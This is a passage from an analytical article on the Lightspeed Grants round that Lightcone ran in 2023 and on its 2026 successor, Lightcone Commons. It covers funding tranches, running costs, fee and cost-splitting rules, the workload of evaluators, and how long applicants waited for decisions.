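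The evaluators also recommended $197,659 for the LTFF, so some of Lightspeed's money went to the fund whose weaknesses had helped inspire the program. Lightcone received nothing from its own round, but SFF's evaluators recommended that it get $410,000.

Well-known applicants did well. Four of the seven past grants that Habryka had held up as examples in June had recipients who appeared on the new list: FAR AI, SERI MATS, the podcaster Daniel Filan and the video maker Robert Miles. This could mean that the evaluators favoured people they knew, or that people who had done good work before were still doing it. The two explanations can't be distinguished without the names of the roughly 500 unsuccessful applicants. Being well known did not guarantee a grant, however. Chen's application for Manifund is missing from the list, although he had co-founded Manifold Markets, another of Habryka's seven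 examples.

Five grants were below $5,000, the minimum request, so these applicants presumably got only part of what they had asked for, as the S-Process allows. One was a $2,200 grant for Filan's podcast, whose earlier grant, which Habryka had praised, was $23,544. Hepburn advised against partial funding in *Uncommon career advice*. He wanted grantmakers to fund a project fully or reject it, rather than give it too little and then be disappointed with the outcome. A small grant is more useful if it closes a gap left by other donors, as some of these may have done.

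Several recipients later attracted much larger sums. In its 2026 round, the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended about $1.84 million for Palisade Research and $1.5 million for PauseAI Global, compared with the $20,000 PauseAI got from Lightspeed. This money came from Tallinn and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Tallinn's continued support is weak evidence that the original grants were good, because he had funded those too. Moskovitz's contribution is somewhat better evidence that other donors saw promise in these groups.

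### The late money

Habryka later explained that Lightcone had obtained more money after sending out its decisions, which led it to reverse some rejections. The SFF announcement divides Lightspeed's grants into two tranches. The first came to about $5.67 million, close to the original budget, and the second, which is probably the late money, came to about $3.95 million.

SFF lists both tranches as Tallinn's money. It also calls him the round's largest funder, which implies there were others, but it names none and lists no Lightspeed grants from them. Habryka had hoped to bring in a good number of new donors. If he did, this total does not include their contributions.

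In the second tranche, 27 applicants received a recommendation after getting none in the first. Three of them, including Wytham Abbey, already had larger speculation grants and so gained nothing. The other 24 got about $1.5 million in total, the largest grant being $191,000 for an AI safety research project. Three teams at the Centre for Effective Altruism, which runs conferences and the Effective Altruism Forum, got $405,000 in total.

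Another $2 million or so went to projects that were already getting money. The recommended grant for Palisade rose from $195,500 to $401,627, and the one for Epistea, a Czech nonprofit, rose from $40,000 to $229,000. Eight projects got an extra $1,000 each.

This was good for the recipients, but a rejection in August was not always final. Someone who had taken a job after Lightcone rejected them might have had to reconsider when Lightcone later offered them a grant. Lightcone could have avoided this by holding all its decisions until it knew the full budget, but then everyone would have waited longer. Since more than 500 of the 600 or so requests got nothing in either tranche, it made sense to answer early and reverse a few rejections later.

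### Why Lightspeed had no list of its own

Someone compiling a record of AI safety funding could not find a list of grants on the Lightspeed website. Another commenter pointed them to SFF's table, and Habryka confirmed that it included Lightspeed's grants. He thought Lightcone should have published its own table, but this had seemed less important once SFF included the grants. He added that Lightcone might release a retrospective soon.

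SFF's table is a poor substitute because it omits the evaluators' reasons for every grant and, for 68 of the 95, the purpose and the receiving charity. Those 68 entries give a short label and an amount, with "TBD via Lightspeed Grant announcement" in place of the missing details. For example, the table shows that "Freestyle Research" got $96,000 and "Vinelight" got $46,000, but not what either planned to do with the money.

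Funders in the round could read the applications and evaluations, so they could see how their money was spent, as Habryka had promised. Everyone else learned less than they would have from one of the LTFF's reports, including potential donors who might have wanted to judge the evaluators' choices before joining a second round. Rejected applicants had no way to see why an evaluator had preferred another project to theirs.

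## Why no second round followed, and the 2026 successor

Habryka had planned to run Lightspeed again, with more money and quicker answers, but Lightcone never held a second round under that name. Hepburn asked him why on the Effective Altruism Forum. The exchange was probably in 2024, since Hepburn compared Lightspeed with the LTFF's slow decisions "last year". Habryka answered that rounds were expensive and that Lightcone had trouble finding anyone to pay for them. FTX was also suing Lightcone.

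### What a round cost

The round took about eight months of Lightcone staff time, in addition to the evaluators' pay. That is roughly two hours for each of the approximately 600 requests, the same amount of time applicants were supposed to spend on the form. Some of the staff time presumably went into adapting the software, so a second round might have needed less.

Much of the eight months of staff time was Habryka's own, which he thought was worth about $700,000 a year to Lightcone. He took no salary because he donated more to Lightcone than it would have paid him, so a salary would only have raised his taxes. At his valuation, the eight months would have been worth about $467,000 if he had done all the work himself, and presumably less because colleagues did much of it. He also said the work drained the whole organisation's attention, but he didn't put a dollar figure on that.

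Habryka thought Lightcone would need around $500,000 a year to keep running rounds, about 5% of what Lightspeed had given away. When asked how Lightcone had paid for the first round's operations, and whether money for the grants themselves would still be a problem if someone covered those costs, he replied without answering either question.

### Who would pay for it

Habryka found it ironic that funding was one of the big bottlenecks for a grant programme. He wrote that Open Philanthropy had told Lightcone it would support only LessWrong, and that this support "soon after disappeared" as well.

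The grant that Open Philanthropy made in October 2023, about two months after Lightspeed's decisions, was slightly broader than that. It was worth $2.96 million over two years, with $2.59 million for LessWrong and "exploratory work on new projects" and $370,000 as an "exit grant" for the rest of Lightcone's work. An exit grant is normally a funder's last payment before it leaves. Lightcone might have been able to count a second Lightspeed round as a new project, but the exit grant supports Habryka's main point that Open Philanthropy was withdrawing from most of Lightcone's work outside LessWrong. The whole exit grant would have funded Lightspeed for about nine months at the rate Habryka thought necessary.

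Lightcone's own finances also got worse. In a late 2024 fundraising appeal, *the lightcone is nothing without its people*, Habryka wrote that a "shifting funding landscape" had left Lightcone needing wider support more than in any previous year. That would have made it hard for Lightcone to subsidise a grant programme.

FTX's bankruptcy estate was also suing Lightcone. Habryka said only that being sued did not combine very well with distributing millions of dollars. A lawsuit would have taken up senior staff's time, and donors might have hesitated to send money through an organisation that could end up owing the estate a large sum.

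Habryka told Hepburn he was interested in reviving Lightspeed but unsure how sustainable it would be. In the meantime, he recommended SFF's speculation grants to anyone who needed money quickly.

### A fee to cover the work

Habryka launched Lightcone Commons in late July 2026, this time with a fee to cover the running costs. According to the Lightcone Commons launch post, funders pay 5% on top of their grants, of which 3% goes to Lightcone and 2% to the evaluators whose recommendations they follow. Funders who give large amounts pay a lower percentage. The $500,000 a year would have been about the same share of Lightspeed's grants as the 5% fee.

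Habryka expected the first round to distribute $15 million to $25 million, and he hoped to run a $20 million round every three months. At that size, the 3% fee would bring in $600,000 per round before discounts. That income has to cover more work than in 2023, including the work of a nonprofit that passes on donations and a company that signs contracts with recipients who aren't charities. Lightcone's income also depends on how much each round distributes, so a $5 million round would bring in only $150,000, though it might attract just as many applications.

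His tentative list of funders came to about $24 million. Tallinn offered $10 million if others put in another $10 million, and Moskovitz offered about $5 million. The list also included about $2 million from the LTFF. The group was much broader than in 2023, when Tallinn funded all the published grants. Moskovitz was one of the main donors to Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, which had long handled his grants. He would now be funding the kind of coordination work it had declined to support.

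Evaluators' pay also changed. Lightspeed paid each evaluator $20,000 regardless of what they recommended. A Lightcone Commons evaluator has to direct $1 million to earn that much, and earns nothing if no funder trusts them. This encourages evaluators to explain their thinking well, but also to tell funders what they want to hear.

Zvi Mowshowitz, an evaluator for the first round, described a related worry in *Introducing Lightcone Commons*. He feared that the role could damage his "epistemic environment", roughly the honesty of what people tell him, but he was less worried than he had been because this had not happened in his four rounds with SFF. A reader of his post asked why Lightcone was coordinating other people's giving when it always seemed close to bankruptcy itself. The fee partly addresses that concern, if enough funders stay.

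### A shorter form

The new application has four required sections: what the applicant is working on, what they would do with funding, who is involved, and logistical details. Applicants can structure the first three however they like. None is about impact on the world, the question Elizabeth had disliked. Lightcone Commons' *Apply for funding* puts the time needed at "a few minutes", compared with one to two hours in 2023. Anyone starting from scratch will surely need longer to make a good case.

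Lightcone imported recent applications from the LTFF, Manifund and the site grantmaking.ai, so some applicants had no form to fill in. Evaluators can also recommend projects that never applied. Applicants can still edit what they have submitted, as they could in 2023. Individuals whose work counts as charitable no longer have to find a fiscal sponsor, because Lightcone provides one.

People with several ideas should submit only those they could carry out together, because different funders might pick different ones. The S-Process still has no good way to handle two projects when only one can go ahead.

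Payments abroad remain a problem too. Habryka called sending money to Russia or India "approximately impossible". A commenter in India pointed out that India's foreign contributions law exempts payments for ordinary commercial services, and asked whether Lightcone could fund research under a contract instead of a grant. Habryka thought this might be a lot easier and said he would look into it. In mid-November the application page still warned people in India that Lightcone probably couldn't pay them.

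### Splitting bills by budget

Lightcone Commons splits the cost of a shared project in proportion to how much each funder or evaluator is giving away. Suppose Ana has $300,000, Ben has $100,000, and both want project P to get $60,000. Ana pays $45,000 and Ben pays $15,000, which is 15% of each budget. An equal split would cost them $30,000 each, or 10% of Ana's budget and 30% of Ben's. If Ben wanted P to get only $40,000, they would split the first $40,000 in the same proportion, and Ana would pay the remaining $20,000 alone.

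This may not be a new rule. In Habryka's only example in *Launching Lightspeed Grants (Apply by July 6th)*, four evaluators contributed equally, and if their budgets were also equal, both rules would give them the same refund.

Proportional splitting makes it easier for small donors to join, since they can support the same projects as Tallinn without using up their money on them. It also gives large donors a reason to understate their budgets. If Ana brought only $100,000 to the platform and gave the rest elsewhere, her share of P would fall to $30,000. Mowshowitz accepted that people could game the system to some extent, but thought it would be obvious if they did.

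### Fewer applications per evaluator

Mowshowitz's account of SFF's 2026 round is evidence of what slows these processes down. He and the other recommenders had more than 200 applications, even after SFF had filtered out those without an initial endorsement. SFF expected each recommender to spend 30 hours on the round, or at most nine minutes per application. Mowshowitz consistently spent more than 30 hours on SFF rounds, sometimes several times more. He already knew many of the applicants and still felt "starved for time".

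He blamed the strain partly on the number of applications and partly on procedures that made recommenders return to all of them several times, often in small chunks. Better software had helped during the round, and he thought it could help much more. But nobody could keep that many applications in their head, and he thought the process was "clearly breaking down".

This is one person's view, and he had a stake in the new platform. But he described a shortage of time to read and judge, whereas Hepburn had worried that a missing parameter would delay the calculation. Lightspeed's five evaluators had about three times as many requests to review, so the same shortage could easily have delayed them.

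Lightcone Commons doesn't require evaluators to attend meetings and lets them ignore applications outside their expertise, as Mowshowitz planned to do. Evaluators need at least 40 to 50 hours to get started and another 20 to 30 each quarter, but they update a standing list of priorities instead of starting over each time.

The risk is that nobody will examine some applications properly. As Habryka understood SFF's process, each application had at least one evaluator investigate it. Lightcone Commons doesn't require this. Its staff screen applications as they arrive, give each one several ratings from one to five stars, and add a score from Pangram, a tool for detecting AI-written text. A commenter asked whether the staff's criteria would end up directing the money. Those criteria could have a lot of influence, because a busy evaluator may never open an application with one star.

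### Slower than 2023, at first

| | Lightspeed, 2023 | Lightcone Commons, first round |
|---|---|---|
| Applications closed | 6 July | 23 August |
| Decisions due | 6 August | about 23 October |
| Days from deadline to decision | 31 | 61 |
| Fast track | answer within 14 days, if requested | limited, with no promised date |
| Payment expected | by the end of August | within a month of the decision |

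The first round of Lightcone Commons allowed twice as long for decisions as Lightspeed had. A LessWrong commenter calculated that with a two-month evaluation period and a round every three months, applicants would wait two to five months. The commenter said this was slower than other major grantmakers and much slower than start-up investors.

Habryka replied that Lightcone was closing applications early only for the first round, because a fixed pool was easier to manage while it got the platform working. After that, he expected waits to average about two months. He hoped to switch to monthly rounds, perhaps in early 2027, which would cut the average wait to two or three weeks. He said he would be surprised if Lightcone Commons did not end up as the fastest funder of its size by a wide margin.

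The commenter was right about the schedule in the launch post, under which someone who applied on 24 August 2026 would wait about five months, until around 23 January. Quarterly rounds could meet Habryka's two-month average if Lightcone accepted applications until about two weeks before each decision, with waits ranging from two weeks to three and a half months. That would still be slow compared with the LTFF's median of 29 days in 2022 and early 2023. Monthly rounds would shorten waits much more, but Habryka had also hoped in 2023 to answer most people within two weeks in later rounds, which were never held.

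The fast track is now called direct grants, which work much like Lightspeed's venture grants. Lightspeed had to borrow SFF's volunteers, but any funder on Lightcone Commons can appoint grantors and choose whether to review each grant before the money goes out. If the next round awards money to a project that a grantor has already funded, the first part of the award repays the grantor. Funders can also partly repay grantors for projects that narrowly missed an award. Habryka aims for most successful applicants in later rounds to get at least part of their money within one or two weeks of applying.

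Other applicants still have to wait for all the funders to finish. Each funder has to approve the final set of grants, and if one changes a budget, all the others can change theirs in response. Habryka said he would arrange a compromise or remove a funder if this went on too long. With eight funders on the tentative list, Hepburn's concern about small hold-ups applies at least as much as it did to Lightspeed. Once the funders lock in their decisions, they must pay within two months or Lightcone will bar them from future rounds.

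By mid-November 2026, the Lightcone Commons website had a report on the first round and a notice that its grants were decided, so the funders had finished at most about three weeks after the target date. Funders can publish their own grants, and evaluators can publish their priorities and how much of each recommendation the funders paid for, which Lightspeed's applicants never got to see.
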